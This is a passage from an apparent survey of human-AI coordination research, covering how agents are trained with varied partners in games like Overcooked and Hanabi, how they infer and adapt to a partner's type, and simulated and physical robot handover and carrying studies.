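Other methods address the same problem. In the *mixed play* of *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, an agent may begin a game with a stranger and finish it with its usual partner, so wrecking the game as soon as it detected a stranger would reduce its own reward. Niklas Lauffer and colleagues require each simulated partner to be a best response to some player. This excludes partners that never do anything sensible, but Wang and colleagues point out that a partner can still sabotage the game in states that never arise when it plays with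 that player.

### Making new partners as the learner improves

ROTATE builds its population of partners during training. In each round, it trains a new partner with whom the current learner has high regret, then trains the learner with all the partners created so far. Without the old partners, the learner could forget one convention while learning the next. Dropping them lowered scores in every task except Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can work alone.

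Wang and colleagues compared ROTATE with six other methods, including Fictitious Co-Play and best-response diversity. They tested them in the five original Overcooked kitchens and a game in which two agents collect apples. For each task, they prepared 9 to 13 unfamiliar partners using self-play, best-response diversity and hand-written rules. ROTATE had the highest average score relative to the best responses in five of the six tasks. The exception was the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, where the best learner had trained with partners who tried to minimise its return, probably because it learned to do everything itself.

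The ranking of methods depended on the test partners. Fictitious Co-Play did especially well with partners made by self-play, which resembled those it had trained with. ROTATE's results varied less across partners. It also matched or beat the other methods when paired with models of human players, but the tests did not include live people.

### A model that generates partners

Any population of training partners is finite, and people's habits may fall between those of its members. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* with GAMMA, which learns a model of many partners and uses it to generate new ones.

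The model's encoder turns the recording of a game into z, a short list of numbers that describes how the partner played. Its decoder takes z and the game so far and predicts the partner's next action. Training rewards accurate predictions and keeps the values of z close to a standard normal distribution. To generate a new partner, the program draws a z from this distribution and uses the decoder to choose the partner's actions. The learner trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a new generated partner in every episode.

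A new value of z can combine one partner's speed with another's route. But a value halfway between those of a partner who tilts left and one who tilts right might produce a partner who hesitates, as people do, or one whose movements make no sense.

GAMMA can also use a small number of human recordings. It first adjusts the model to fit them, then encodes them and averages the encodings to get z̄. It draws new partners from a normal distribution centred on z̄, so the learner trains more often with partners that behave like people.

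Liang and colleagues tested nine agents with 80 people recruited online, using Counter Circuit and a harder version in which players can cook onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. In the harder kitchen, a learner trained with a simulated population scored 64, while one trained with a GAMMA model of the same population scored 88. The GAMMA version that also used human recordings did best in both kitchens, beating the strongest older method by 60% in Counter Circuit and 43% in the harder kitchen.

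The study also complicates the 2021 conclusion about human data. In the harder kitchen, the best of the older methods was the one that trained with a single model of human play. Unlike Strouse and colleagues, Liang and colleagues had 20 to 50 human games to learn from. But when GAMMA learned only from those games, it improved on the single human model in only one of the two kitchens.

### Varying the surroundings

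A partner's behaviour also depends on the environment. In 2025, Kunal Jha and colleagues trained an agent only with itself (self-play) in many randomly generated kitchens and found that it cooperated well with people. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), Zhang, Liang and colleagues asked whether varying the partners as well would help.

Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP) trains several self-play agents across generated kitchens and keeps copies of each from early, middle and late in training. A new learner then trains with these partners, also in varied kitchens. The learner is also trained to predict the next state of the game, which requires some idea of what the partner will do.

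In a simple game, two agents earned a reward by standing on the same one of two goals. Agents trained with the goals in fixed places failed when the goals moved, even if they had practised with several partners. Agents trained by self-play across many layouts could handle the moved goals but did worse with unfamiliar partners. When both the layout and the partner were new, they earned about half as much as the CECP agents, so training on varied layouts had not stopped them from forming private conventions.

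CECP also learned to respond to differences in skill. In one Coordination Ring situation, the agent held an onion near a pot containing one onion, while a pot farther away had two. It usually used the nearer pot when its partner was well trained, apparently relying on the partner to bring the last onion. With a less trained partner, it tended to fill the farther pot so that at least one soup would cook.

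For the human test, Zhang and colleagues recruited 73 people online and assigned each to Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Each person played one short game with each of six agents, including Fictitious Co-Play and the agent trained by self-play across kitchens. CECP scored significantly higher on average than each of the other five. People also rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. CECP had never trained in the two test kitchens, while four of the other methods had.

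The main uncertainty is which part of CECP's training caused its advantage. The training combined varied partners, varied kitchens and the prediction task, but the human test compared only complete agents. Scores between separately trained agents fell clearly without the prediction task, so variety doesn't explain the whole advantage. Each person also played with each agent only once, so luck in individual games could have affected the results.

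*State blocking* varies the task without changing the room. The training program picks a state, such as standing at a certain spot with an onion, and penalises the simulated partner for coming near it. With one blocked state, the partner's reward becomes

r − α/(d + ε)

where r is the normal reward, d is the distance from the blocked state, α sets the size of the penalty and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The partner has to find another way to do the task. The learner receives the normal reward and trains half the time with such partners and half the time with copies of itself.

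Blocking some states would make the partner useless. For example, a partner that can't go near the plates can't help serve soup. The program therefore estimates how much blocking each state reduces the return, and gradually becomes less likely to block the states with the largest effect.

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* reports a study in which 40 people each played 35 one-minute games, one with each of seven agents in each of five kitchens. They did not know which agent they were playing with. The state-blocking agent had the highest score in all five kitchens (p < 0.001) and collided with people least often for each soup delivered. The average number of deliveries per game is available for six of the agents:

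| How the agent trained | Soups delivered per game with people |
|---|---|
| State blocking | 2.9 |
| Copies of itself that sometimes act at random | 2.6 |
| A population rewarded for varied actions | 2.1 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 1.4 |
| GAMMA | 1.4 |
| Self-play | 1.2 |

Self-play with some random actions, a much simpler method, performed almost as well as state blocking. The researchers also chose the penalty and the number of blocked states separately for each kitchen, which probably helped their own agent.

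Some of the older methods may have been at a disadvantage. In Asymmetric Advantages, where almost any competent partner is good enough, separately trained self-play agents scored 499 when paired. GAMMA agents scored 240, and agents trained with the population rewarded for varied actions scored only 64. This last group had apparently not learned the task well, so the study is weak evidence that the older methods do badly with people when properly trained.

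### When more variety does not help

A designer should not necessarily make the partners as different as possible. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the partners in four populations acted in the same situations, on a scale where 0 means they all act alike.

| Population | Average difference | Difference between the two most similar partners |
|---|---|---|
| CECP | 0.299 | 0.089 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0.309 | 0.067 |
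| Rewarded for varied actions | 0.336 | 0.005 |
| Trained for different conventions, with mixed play | 0.429 | 0.079 |

CECP had the lowest average difference between training partners but did best with people. CECP also differed from the other methods in several other ways, so this does not prove that variety is unimportant. The average is also a poor guide to whether partners need different responses, because it counts Ann's changes of grip as well as Cat's tilt. The population rewarded for varied actions had a higher average, yet two of its partners were almost identical in one kitchen.

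Covering a wider range of partners can also mean including less competent ones. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, agents from different training runs scored 168 together in Counter Circuit. The score fell to 119 when the program chose which states to block without considering how much blocking them would hurt performance. Without any partners created by blocking, it was 38. Blocking more than one state at a time also lowered the score in Counter Circuit, although blocking two worked best in Coordination Ring.

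Training partners can also be too helpful. In Counter Circuit, raising ROTATE's bonus for competence increased the learner's score with its training partners, but a medium bonus gave the best results with unfamiliar ones. In the apple game, higher bonuses improved both scores, so a designer would have to tune the bonus for each task.

The success of Fictitious Co-Play seems to contradict this, because a third of its partners were completely untrained. The difference may be that a learner paired with an untrained cook can usually still cook alone and earn more by doing it well, while a saboteur prevents this. In Forced Coordination, where neither cook can serve a dish alone, an untrained partner is probably almost as uninformative as a saboteur.

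Requiring competence can exclude realistic partners too. Wang and colleagues describe a robot chef in a narrow kitchen that stops for the rest of the game if anyone comes too close. A saboteur might behave the same way, but this robot could just have a strict safety rule. They therefore define sabotage by what the training objective encourages, not by how the partner behaves. A person carrying a table with a robot may also put it down for good after the robot bumps into her. If no training partner reacts this way, the learner has less reason to avoid bumping into people.

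Methods for increasing variety can also leave out choices that people make. In the harder kitchen of Liang and colleagues, the population trained for different conventions with mixed play never learned to use tomatoes. Combining an onion strategy with a tomato strategy can ruin the soup irreversibly, and mixed play discourages populations in which this happens. GAMMA, when trained on that population, produced no tomato cooks either. For the best version of GAMMA, the researchers deliberately narrowed the range of generated partners to those close to the players in the human recordings. Its advantage can't be attributed to the narrower range alone, because they had also adjusted the model to fit the recordings.

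## Adapting to a partner during the task

A robot that has practised with a varied population may learn one response that works tolerably well for everybody, such as walking at a moderate pace. Or it may learn to recognise what sort of partner it has, so that after a few trips it speeds up with a fit customer and slows down with one who needs rests. In both cases the designer can fix the policy before delivery. A *memoryless* policy chooses each action from the current state alone, whereas an *adaptive* policy also uses the partner's past actions.

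A robot that waits and then follows the tilt of the table can work with both Ann and Cat without remembering anything about either of them, because it can feel the tilt at that moment. A robot needs memory when it has to act before its partner's choice becomes visible.

### How much a memoryless policy can lose

Ghosh, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Deployment of Robust Cooperative AI Agents*, studied an assistant that meets an unfamiliar user after its release. Each user has a type θ, which determines both how she acts and how much the assistant earns by helping her in different ways. The designer knows the range of possible types but not which one the assistant will meet. The best memoryless policy, by their criterion, is the one with the lowest maximum regret:

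min over π of max over θ of [J(π\*, θ) − J(π, θ)]

Here J(π, θ) is the return of policy π with a user of type θ, and π\* is the best response to that type. Ghosh and colleagues proved that, for any bound, there is a task in which this regret exceeds the bound for at least one type of user, even under the best memoryless policy.

The game with ten equal levers shows how this can happen. Suppose there are ten types of partner, each type always pulls its own lever, and the state doesn't record earlier pulls. A memoryless policy can still do no better than pull at random, so it earns 0.1 per round on average. With endless rounds and a discount factor of 0.99, its return is 10, while the best response earns 100. With a discount factor of 0.999, the figures are 100 and 1,000, so the regret grows from 90 to 900. A robot that remembers its partner's first pull loses only 0.9 on average in either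 case, because it guesses only once.

The proof shows that memoryless robots do badly in some tasks, but it doesn't show that most tasks are like this. If the door lets the table through only with a left tilt, a memoryless robot loses nothing by always tilting left. The proof also assumes that the user follows a fixed rule and does not respond to the assistant. After its release, the assistant can see what the user does but receives no rewards, so it can't keep learning by trial and error.

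Ghosh and colleagues also calculated how much an adaptive assistant can lose by misjudging the user. If its estimate of her type is off by at most ε and it plays the best response to that estimate, its loss is no more than

εαR/(1 − γ) + I√(2βε)R/(1 − γ)²

where R is the largest reward in one step, and α and β measure how quickly the rewards and the user's behaviour change from one type to the next. I runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the user's actions affect what happens next.

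With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01, and α and β both equal to 1, the first term is R. The total reward for the task is at most 100R, so the assistant loses at most 1% of that when the user works at the far end of the room (I = 0). If I = 1, the second term is about 1,414R, far more than the total reward available. The guarantee is therefore informative when the partners hardly affect each other, but not when they are holding the same table.

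One experiment used a game on a grid of 25 squares. A simulated user collected two kinds of fruit, each of which she valued between −1 and 1. The assistant earned points for collecting fruit she liked and lost points for bumping into her or getting too close. It estimated her tastes from her movements by *inverse reinforcement learning*, working backwards from someone's actions to the rewards that would explain them. One version of the assistant kept a library of best responses to different users and used the one for the user most similar to its estimate. The other was a single network that took the estimate as an input.

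Across 441 types of user, both versions of the adaptive assistant had a much smaller worst-case loss than three assistants that did not adapt. The memoryless policy with the lowest maximum regret kept away from the user and from both kinds of fruit, which was safe with every user but didn't help those who wanted fruit. The adaptive assistants had plenty of evidence, though, because the simulated user planned her route as if the assistant weren't there and behaved the same way for up to 1,000 episodes of 500 steps.

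### Working out the partner's type

A common design is a library with one response for each type of partner. PLASTIC, which Samuel Barrett and colleagues described in 2017, also uses best-response policies. In earlier work that Ghosh and colleagues cite, Stefanos Nikolaidis and colleagues grouped human users into types so that a robot could identify a new user's type during the task and apply the matching policy.

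The usual way to identify a type is Bayes' rule. Suppose a robot carries several tables through the same door with one person, who belongs to one of two types. Type L tilts the table left on 90% of trips, and type R does so on 20%. The robot has no reason to favour either at first, so it gives each a probability of 0.5. After l left tilts and r right tilts, the odds of L against R are

(0.9/0.2)ˡ × (0.1/0.8)ʳ = 4.5ˡ × 0.125ʳ

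and the robot's belief in L is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

| What the robot has seen | Odds of L against R | Belief in L |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.50 |
| One left tilt | 4.5 | 0.82 |
| Two left tilts | 20.25 | 0.95 |
| Ten left tilts | 3.4 million | 0.9999997 |
| Ten left, then seven right | 1.6 | 0.62 |
| Ten left, then eight right | 0.2 | 0.17 |

After two trips, the robot assigns a fairly high probability to one type. But if the person tilts left ten times and then starts tilting right, perhaps because her left wrist hurts, the robot needs to see eight tilts to the right before it rates type R as more likely. This delay comes from assuming that her type can't change. If that were true, Bayes' rule would give the correct answer, because the run of right tilts would be a rare streak.

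A robot can also act to learn what its partner intends. Ghosh and colleagues mention planners, developed by Owen Macindoe and colleagues, that may choose an action for this reason. A robot carrying a table with a person could nudge it slightly to the left before the doorway and sense whether the person goes along. This might save a trip or two of watching, but the response would be harder to interpret than a tilt the person made unprompted, because an obliging person may follow a nudge in either direction.

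### Partners who change

A simple remedy is to assume that the person might have changed type since the last trip. If the designer puts the chance of this at 5%, a belief of b in type L becomes

0.95b + 0.05(1 − b)

before each new trip. The robot then never becomes more than about 98.5% sure of type L, however many left tilts it sees. After ten of them, one right tilt lowers its belief to 0.65 and a second lowers it to 0.18.

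Suppose the team earns 1 if the robot commits in advance to the tilt the person chooses and 0 if it commits to the other one. The penalty for waiting to feel the tilt is slightly larger than in the earlier examples, so a robot that waits earns 0.8. An adaptive robot commits in advance only when it expects to earn more than 0.8. The person tilts left on ten trips and right on the next seven.

| Robot | Trips 1–2 | Trips 3–10 | Trips 11–17 | Total |
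|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always waits | 1.6 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 13.6 |
| Infers her type, assumes it never changes | 1.6 | 8.0 | 0 | 9.6 |
| Infers her type, allows a 5% chance of change | 1.6 | 8.0 | 4.8 | 14.4 |

Both adaptive robots start committing on the third trip and gain 1.6 over the next eight. The robot that assumes its partner's type is fixed then gets the table stuck seven times in a row. It ends up well behind the robot that remembers nothing, so adapting under the wrong assumption can be worse than not adapting. The robot that allows for its partner's type to change gets the table stuck once and goes back to waiting.

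Allowing for change also has a drawback. A person of type L who has not changed will still tilt right on one trip in ten, and each slip makes the cautious robot wait on the next two trips. If she tilts left on both, the team loses 0.4 by waiting. The right setting depends on whether people slip more often than they change, which the designer may not know. This may be why the agents in the pilot by Ni and colleagues tended to do better when they judged a player by a longer stretch of play.

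A 5% chance of change treats the person as if she changed at random. People often change because of what the robot did. Parekh and Losey, in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, model this with a robot arm and a person who each build a tower over many rounds, where the robot earns a reward if the towers match. In round i the person follows a strategy zⁱ, such as adding an orange block. The strategy stays constant during the round and then changes according to

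zⁱ⁺¹ = f(zⁱ, τⁱ)

where τⁱ is the robot's record of its own states, actions and rewards in that round. The function f describes how this person reacts. A collaborative person copies the robot's last block, a competitive one avoids it, and an independent one ignores it. A different person may have a different f, and one person's f may change without warning, for example if she becomes more competitive over time.

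The robot never observes z or f. Parekh and Losey's method, RILI, learns to predict both from the robot's own record and chooses actions that should earn a high reward over repeated rounds. Since the person's next strategy depends on what the robot does now, the robot can learn to influence it. In one of their examples, the robot earns more for blocks it can reach easily, so it learns to act in ways that lead the person to reach for those blocks too. This raises the reward, but the person has adjusted to the robot and may have preferred other blocks.

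Parekh and Losey also derive a lower limit on the robot's expected reward with new people, based on its results with earlier ones. The limit holds with high probability if the new people come from the same distribution as the earlier ones. It covers the average person in that distribution, so it may not hold for an unusual customer or for a firm that moves into a different market.

The RILI paper reports that the method earned higher rewards than earlier methods in two studies with people. One used the tower task, with 30 rounds per person, and the other used a game of tag in which the robot tried to catch the person, so it tested prediction more than cooperation. The model suits tasks that divide naturally into rounds, but it can't represent a person who changes strategy within a round. If a round is one trip carrying a table, for example, the person might change her mind in the doorway.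 Ni and colleagues saw players' closest match change within a one-minute game.

### Partner models that a network learns

Both the two-type robot and the fruit-gathering assistant need a designer to specify in advance how partners can differ. A neural network can instead learn this from practice. It compresses the history of play into a short list of numbers, and the policy chooses an action based on these numbers and the current observation. GAMMA used a similar list to generate training partners, but here the robot keeps updating the list during the task.

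Two well-known methods of this kind are LIAM and MeLIBA. LIAM trains the network to infer hidden information about the partner from the learner's own experience. MeLIBA uses *meta-learning*, in which an agent practises adapting to many partners so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. The aim is to approximate the result of applying Bayes' rule to a proper list of partner types. The agent in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, which did well with people in a cooking game, belongs to this broad family.

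A robot may not need a separate model of its partner. A *recurrent* network carries memory from one step to the next, and ordinary reinforcement learning can train it to remember whatever helps increase the return. Ruaridh Mon-Williams and colleagues reported in 2025 that recurrent agents learn to model their partners without being instructed to, but only when the task requires it. If that holds generally, designers could focus on better training partners and let the network learn what to remember.

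### A controlled comparison

A comparison of these approaches is only fair if each has had similar tuning and training. *JaxAHT* (2026) presents a software library for making such comparisons and a large test of methods for ad hoc teamwork. The library can do many training runs at once on a single graphics processor. Training LIAM 300 times took 126 minutes, compared with an estimated 202 hours for an older version of the code. This speed made extensive tuning practical.

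The researchers used five tasks. Two were foraging games, in which agents collect food on a grid 7 or 12 squares wide. Two were the Overcooked kitchens Cramped Room and Coordination Ring. The fifth was Mini Hanabi, which has three colours and three ranks instead of five of each. They left out full Hanabi because tuning every method on it would have taken too much computation. They also left out two other Overcooked kitchens, Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, because earlier work had found that they do little to separate good methods from bad ones.

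For most pairings of method and task, the researchers tried 140 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate. They kept the combination that did best with a set of validation partners, who appeared in neither the training nor the final test, to avoid choosing settings that happened to suit the test partners. The settings strongly affected performance, which casts doubt on older comparisons that tuned some methods more than others.

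They also fixed the number of simulated steps for each task, giving Coordination Ring about twice as many as the others because agents learn it more slowly.

| Type of method | Stage | Steps, four tasks | Steps, Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains only the learner | Tuning | 7 million | 15 million |
| Trains only the learner | Final training | 30 million | 60 million |
| Also creates the training partners | Tuning | 130 million | 260 million |
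| Also creates the training partners | Final training | 195 million | 390 million |

Some of the held-out partners were trained with reinforcement learning, including methods that reward partners for needing different responses. Others followed hand-written rules. One foraging partner, for example, does not approach a piece of food until its teammate is standing next to it. In Overcooked, one partner only puts onions in pots, another only handles plates and finished soup, and a third does the whole job. The Overcooked set also had partners that imitate the human games recorded by Carroll and colleagues, and the foraging set had a policy based on 1,299 games from a study of 180 people. The library has no human-based partners of its own for Hanabi.

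The researchers compared LIAM and MeLIBA with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to test whether an explicit partner model helps. They trained each method with two partner populations, one from Fictitious Co-Play and one with more varied conventions, and repeated the final training with five random seeds. They scored each method by its average return as a share of the estimated best response's return.

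| Task | LIAM compared with PPO | MeLIBA compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging, both grids | About the same | About the same |
| Cramped Room | Better | Much better |
| Coordination Ring | No clear advantage | Much better |
| Mini Hanabi | Much worse | Much worse |

The PPO agents used the same kind of recurrent network as the others, so they too could adapt to a partner. The comparison therefore tests the effect of a separate training objective for modelling the partner, rather than adaptation itself. That objective added little in foraging and harmed performance in Hanabi. The researchers suggest that the PPO agents already learned what they needed to know about their partners, and that the extra objective competed with earning a high return.

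Their explanation for Overcooked is that the cooks have to take complementary roles. With a partner who only handles onions, the learner has to fetch plates and serve the soup. If the learner carries onions too, the pots fill up and no soup is served. The best response therefore changes sharply from one partner to the next, and a compact description of the partner may make it easier to learn. This is plausible, but it remains a hypothesis because the study did not vary the roles while keeping everything else the same. It is also unclear when the benefit appears. According to the paper's main text, MeLIBA did better with both training populations, but a caption links the advantage to the more varied one.

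Gessler and colleagues found that separately trained self-play agents cooperated almost perfectly in Cramped Room, but those agents could all do the whole cooking job. The partners in *JaxAHT* include specialists that will only ever do half of it, which makes its result in Cramped Room less surprising. Whether a robot needs a model of its partner thus depends on the range of partners as well as on the room.

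No method was best on every task. Among those that also create training partners, ROTATE, Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi (the mixed-play method) did best overall, and each came first on at least one task. Fictitious Co-Play is the simplest of the three, and later methods were designed to overcome its limitations. The researchers suspect that it looked worse in some earlier studies because those studies controlled less strictly for computation.

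The study at first underestimated the best possible return with some test partners. To estimate it, the researchers trained agents for 10 million steps with one partner each, tested all of these agents with every partner, and took the highest score for each partner. For a few of the foraging partners, they could work out the true maximum instead. Agents from the main comparison sometimes beat the estimates, although they had never trained with the test partners. They had apparently learned things from practice with a range of partners that were hard to learn from a single difficult one. Before calculating the final scores, the researchers raised the estimates to the best returns they had seen.

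Underestimating the best possible score with a partner makes a robot look better than it is. If the robot scores 60 and the best possible score is 100 but is estimated at 80, its ratio appears to be 0.75 instead of 0.6, and its regret appears to be 20 instead of 40. Training methods that select partners by regret would then give the robot too little practice with a partner who is difficult but manageable, because nobody has yet found out how well a robot could do with that partner.

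All of the test partners were fixed programs, including those based on human games. None of them tired, learned the agent's habits or got annoyed with it. The results are good evidence about recognising an unfamiliar but stable partner in small games, but they don't show how any of these methods would deal with a person who changes during the task, such as someone whose wrist starts to hurt on the eleventh trip.

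### Learning from the record of play

Large sequence models, the kind of network behind chatbots, can often learn a new task from examples in their input without any change to their weights. This ability, called *in-context learning*, seems well suited to a robot that must adapt to a new partner. The agents tested by Jing and colleagues were meant to adapt this way, but they showed no clear improvement over the course of play. Their training may partly explain why.

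One method, Algorithm Distillation, trains a model on recordings of other agents learning. Each recording follows an agent from its first random moves to competent play with one partner, and the model learns to predict the agent's next action. If the model captures the pattern of improvement, it should also improve with a new partner. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer instead learns to predict what the fully trained agent would have done, given a sample of play with the same partner. Jing and colleagues also tested a third model, adapted from AMAGO, which learned from the same recordings but was trained directly to achieve a high return.

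The training partners were 80 policies produced by reinforcement learning. The test partners followed hand-written rules and ranged from a cook who contributed very little to one who could do the whole job. The partners were new in both tests, but the kitchens were new only in the second.

| Agent | Average return, familiar kitchens | Average return, new kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm Distillation | 8.1 | 2.6 |
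| Decision-Pretrained Transformer | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| AMAGO, trained on recordings | 8.3 | 3.4 |
| Random baseline | 7.4 | 8.0 |

Scores varied so much between partners and kitchens that the small differences here mean little. The averages also obscure two different situations. In four of the six familiar kitchens, teams with the most capable partner scored about 40 whoever the other cook was, because that partner needed no help. In a harder kitchen, the random baseline scored 0, Algorithm Distillation −7.9 and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer −15.9. The random cook probably avoided the penalty for wrong dishes by hardly ever serving anything, so a score below random does not mean the trained agents understood the game less well.

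The agents scored low and, more importantly, barely improved with practice. Over 100 episodes with the same partner, their average returns in the last 20 were little higher than in the first 20. Jing and colleagues tried giving the models a longer history (up to 10,000 steps), the partner's exact actions, larger networks and a recurrent memory. Some changes raised some scores, but none produced agents that clearly got better with practice. The agents did moderately better with new partners that, like the training partners, had been trained by reinforcement learning, but they still did not improve strongly during play.

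One possible reason is that each recording begins with an agent that can't cook, so much of the improvement it shows comes from learning to cook and only some from getting used to a partner. The recordings also keep just the first 100 steps of each 400-step game. The recurrent agents in *JaxAHT* practised with many partners and received more reward when they responded well to each, which gave them a more direct incentive to notice differences between partners. The two studies used different versions of Overcooked and different test partners, so comparing their scores can't show which form of training is better.

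### Agreeing by talking

When a robot can ask its partner what she plans to do, asking is faster and more direct than inferring it from her behaviour. Talking can also synchronise part of their policies during the task. If the person says "left" before the doorway and the robot understands her, the two have a shared plan for that trip, even though they had none when they met.

The value of the word depends on whether both take it the same way. Suppose the robot considers left and right equally likely, and the person does what she says 95% of the time. If the robot is sure what she means, hearing "left" raises its belief in a left tilt to 0.95. That is well above the 0.8 it can earn by waiting, so it should commit. But the two are probably facing each other across the table, and her left is the robot's right. If there is a 20% chance that the robot has misread whose left she means, its belief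 rises only to

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77

and it should still wait. With a 50% chance of misreading, the word tells it nothing. "Towards the window" would avoid the problem, as long as there is only one window.

When partners can use language, part of the coordination problem becomes agreeing on what the words mean. Parekh and Losey exclude methods in which agents learn a communication protocol together, because their robot and its human partner have no channel that both are known to understand. The language models in the cat and dog game similarly failed because they could signal with a light but had not agreed on what it meant. Jing and colleagues leave to future work the question of when conversation helps a team and when an agent has to infer its partner's intentions from behaviour alone.

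Results from software agents only partly apply to robots that work with people. A program can usually wait for a reply, but a person holding up one end of a table may not want to discuss the plan. She may also agree to tilt the table left and then find that her grip won't allow it, whereas two programs that agree on a plan can often carry it out exactly. However, she and the robot can feel what the other is doing through the table, which text agents can't do. A robot could use speech to settle the plan before the lift and rely on touch once they are moving, provided that it lets a firm pull to the right override what she said a moment earlier.

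## What tests on physical tasks show

An agent in Overcooked that can't predict its partner may stand still, and the team loses only time. Standing still is riskier for a robot that is carrying a table with a person. She has to hold up her end while the robot waits, and if she is already walking, the table may push the robot off balance or slide out of its hands.

### What a shared object adds

A table passes forces between the partners who carry it. If the person applies a force f along its length and the robot applies a force g, a table of mass m accelerates at

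a = (f + g)/m

If the person and the robot pull the table in opposite directions with 40 newtons each, their forces f and g sum to zero and the table doesn't move. A camera would not reveal the disagreement, so the robot has to measure the force at its own hands, g. It can then calculate the person's force as f = ma − g, where m is the table's mass and a is its acceleration.

People keep moving while a robot decides what to do. In *Learning Human-Robot Collaboration via Heterogeneous-Agent Lyapunov Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to move objects with a person. Its policy chooses a new command twice a second, and a separate controller runs 50 times a second to carry out that command and keep the robot upright. A person walking slowly, at half a metre per second, moves 25 cm between commands.

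A robot that guesses wrong can hurt someone, and stopping is not always the safest response. Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *HABIT*, recorded people operating two robot arms by remote control while another person worked at the same table. In an early version of one task, the operators stopped the arms when the other person approached. A robot trained on those recordings often collided with people. After the researchers told the operators to pull the arms back instead, the robot learned to move out of the way. A robot holding up a table can't safely pull its arms back, so the designer has to find a safe response for each task.

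### A convention about timing

Joint training can determine when partners act as well as what they do. In *When Will You Hand It Over?*, Khoshnazar, Degany and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated humanoid that takes a half-kilogram parcel from a partner. The robot stood on a fixed base, so it could not fall. The partner was a simulated hand. Its policy learned alongside the robot's and controlled how fast the hand reached out and when it tried to let go.

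A handover counted as a success only if the robot held the parcel alone for half a second after a transfer without rough handling. The parcel could not slip more than 3 cm in the robot's grasp, and the robot could not press on the partner's hand with more than 20 newtons, about four times the parcel's weight. The two hands together had to support at least half of the parcel's weight for all but a tenth of a second.

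Two robots, each trained with its own partner from a different random seed, succeeded in 95.0% and 89.5% of handovers with those partners. Each succeeded in only 30.5% with scripted partners it had never met.

Cross-play would not have exposed this weakness. When the two robots swapped partners, they still succeeded 96.0% and 79.5% of the time, because both training runs had arrived at the same timing. The partner shared the robot's reward, which any delay reduced, so it always began to reach at once and usually had its arm fully extended about a second later. The robots learned to reach immediately and take the parcel while it was still moving, about two-thirds of the way through the partner's reach.

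In about half of the training episodes, the robot practised with one of up to eight frozen copies of the partner from earlier in the run. These copies had learned under the same reward and had the same timing, so they added no new behaviour. Earlier copies had helped in Fictitious Co-Play because they were less skilled and the agent had to respond to them differently.

To confirm the cause, Khoshnazar and colleagues changed one feature of the partner at a time, without retraining the robots. They repeated the test with each robot's own partner, so the second robot's score differs slightly from the one above.

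| Partner | Success, first robot | Success, second robot |
|---|---|---|
| Own partner, unchanged | 95.0% | 87.0% |
| Own partner, unable to slow down for the robot | 93.5% | 81.5% |
| Own partner, starting 1 second late | 6.0% | 33.5% |
| Scripted partner, unchanged | 30.5% | 30.5% |
| Scripted partner, earliest start | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| Scripted partner, earliest start with a fast, smooth reach | 80.0% | 65.0% |

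With its usual partner, the first robot met the parcel with an open hand, 9 cm from where the partner meant to offer it, and formed a stable grasp in 99% of trials. When the same partner started late, the robot met the parcel 30 cm from that point with its hand already 42% closed, and formed a stable grasp in 13% of trials.

This failure has both of the causes that Gessler and colleagues separated in Overcooked. The robot relied on a convention about the start time, and a late start put it in a position it had not practised. Unlike two people carrying a table, who have to tilt it the same way, these partners don't need to agree on a start time. A robot that watches the hand and takes the parcel when it arrives can work with both early and late partners.

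The researchers therefore made the partner's hand stay still for a random time, up to 1 second, at the start of each training episode. The robot could not observe the length of the delay, and the partner lost no reward for it. After 300 further training updates, both robots succeeded in about 80% of handovers with the scripted partners. Control robots that had the same extra training without the delay succeeded in 35% and 41%. In a wider set of test conditions, the repaired robots' share of episodes with contact above 20 newtons fell from 10.7% and 7.9% to 1.9% and 2.5%.

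The repair worked about equally well when the researchers froze the partner's policy and trained only the robot. Practice with unpredictable starts apparently mattered more for the robot than having a partner that could learn.

The scripted partners started after 0.2 to 1.2 seconds, which mostly overlaps with the delays used in training. A harder test used partners that started later than any in training. One robot's success rate with these partners rose from 23.5% to 77.0%, and the other's rose from 11.0% to 55.5%.

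Every robot failed with one scripted partner, which withdrew for good if the parcel moved more than 3 cm before the partner let go. Khoshnazar and colleagues gave the robots extra practice with partners that let go only once the robot held still, but success with the strict partner stayed below 5%. The robots had learned to hold still only after an initial tug.

This study involved no people or physical robots, and the simulated robot received exact positions instead of camera images. The study explains well how a timing convention can arise, but it can't show how much of the difficulty people and robots have working together comes from timing.

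Song and colleagues found a similar problem with physical robots that learned by imitation. In one HABIT task, a person points to a container and the robot puts a bread roll in it. When the person in the recordings always pointed straight after the instruction, the trained robot began to move before the person pointed. The researchers then retrained the robot with waits that varied from 0 to 30 seconds, and it could wait for gestures that came up to four minutes late.

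### Scripted partners and partners that learn

Zhang, Niu and colleagues also trained their robot in simulation. A second simulated humanoid stood in for the person and learned at the same time as the robot. Unlike the human proxies in Hanabi, it did not imitate recordings of people. The pair learned to push an object through an opening, carry one through narrow passages, and manoeuvre a long board.

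The researchers were concerned that two policies learning at once can chase each other's changes. Each policy's update assumes that the other policy will stay as it is, so the two updates together may not be the best change for the team. They call the mismatch the *rationality gap*. If u is the list of changes that the two agents would make separately, and v is the direction that increases the team's return fastest, the gap is

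V = ½‖u − v‖²

or half the squared distance between them. Their method, HALO, looks for the update closest to u that is also expected to shrink the gap by a set amount.

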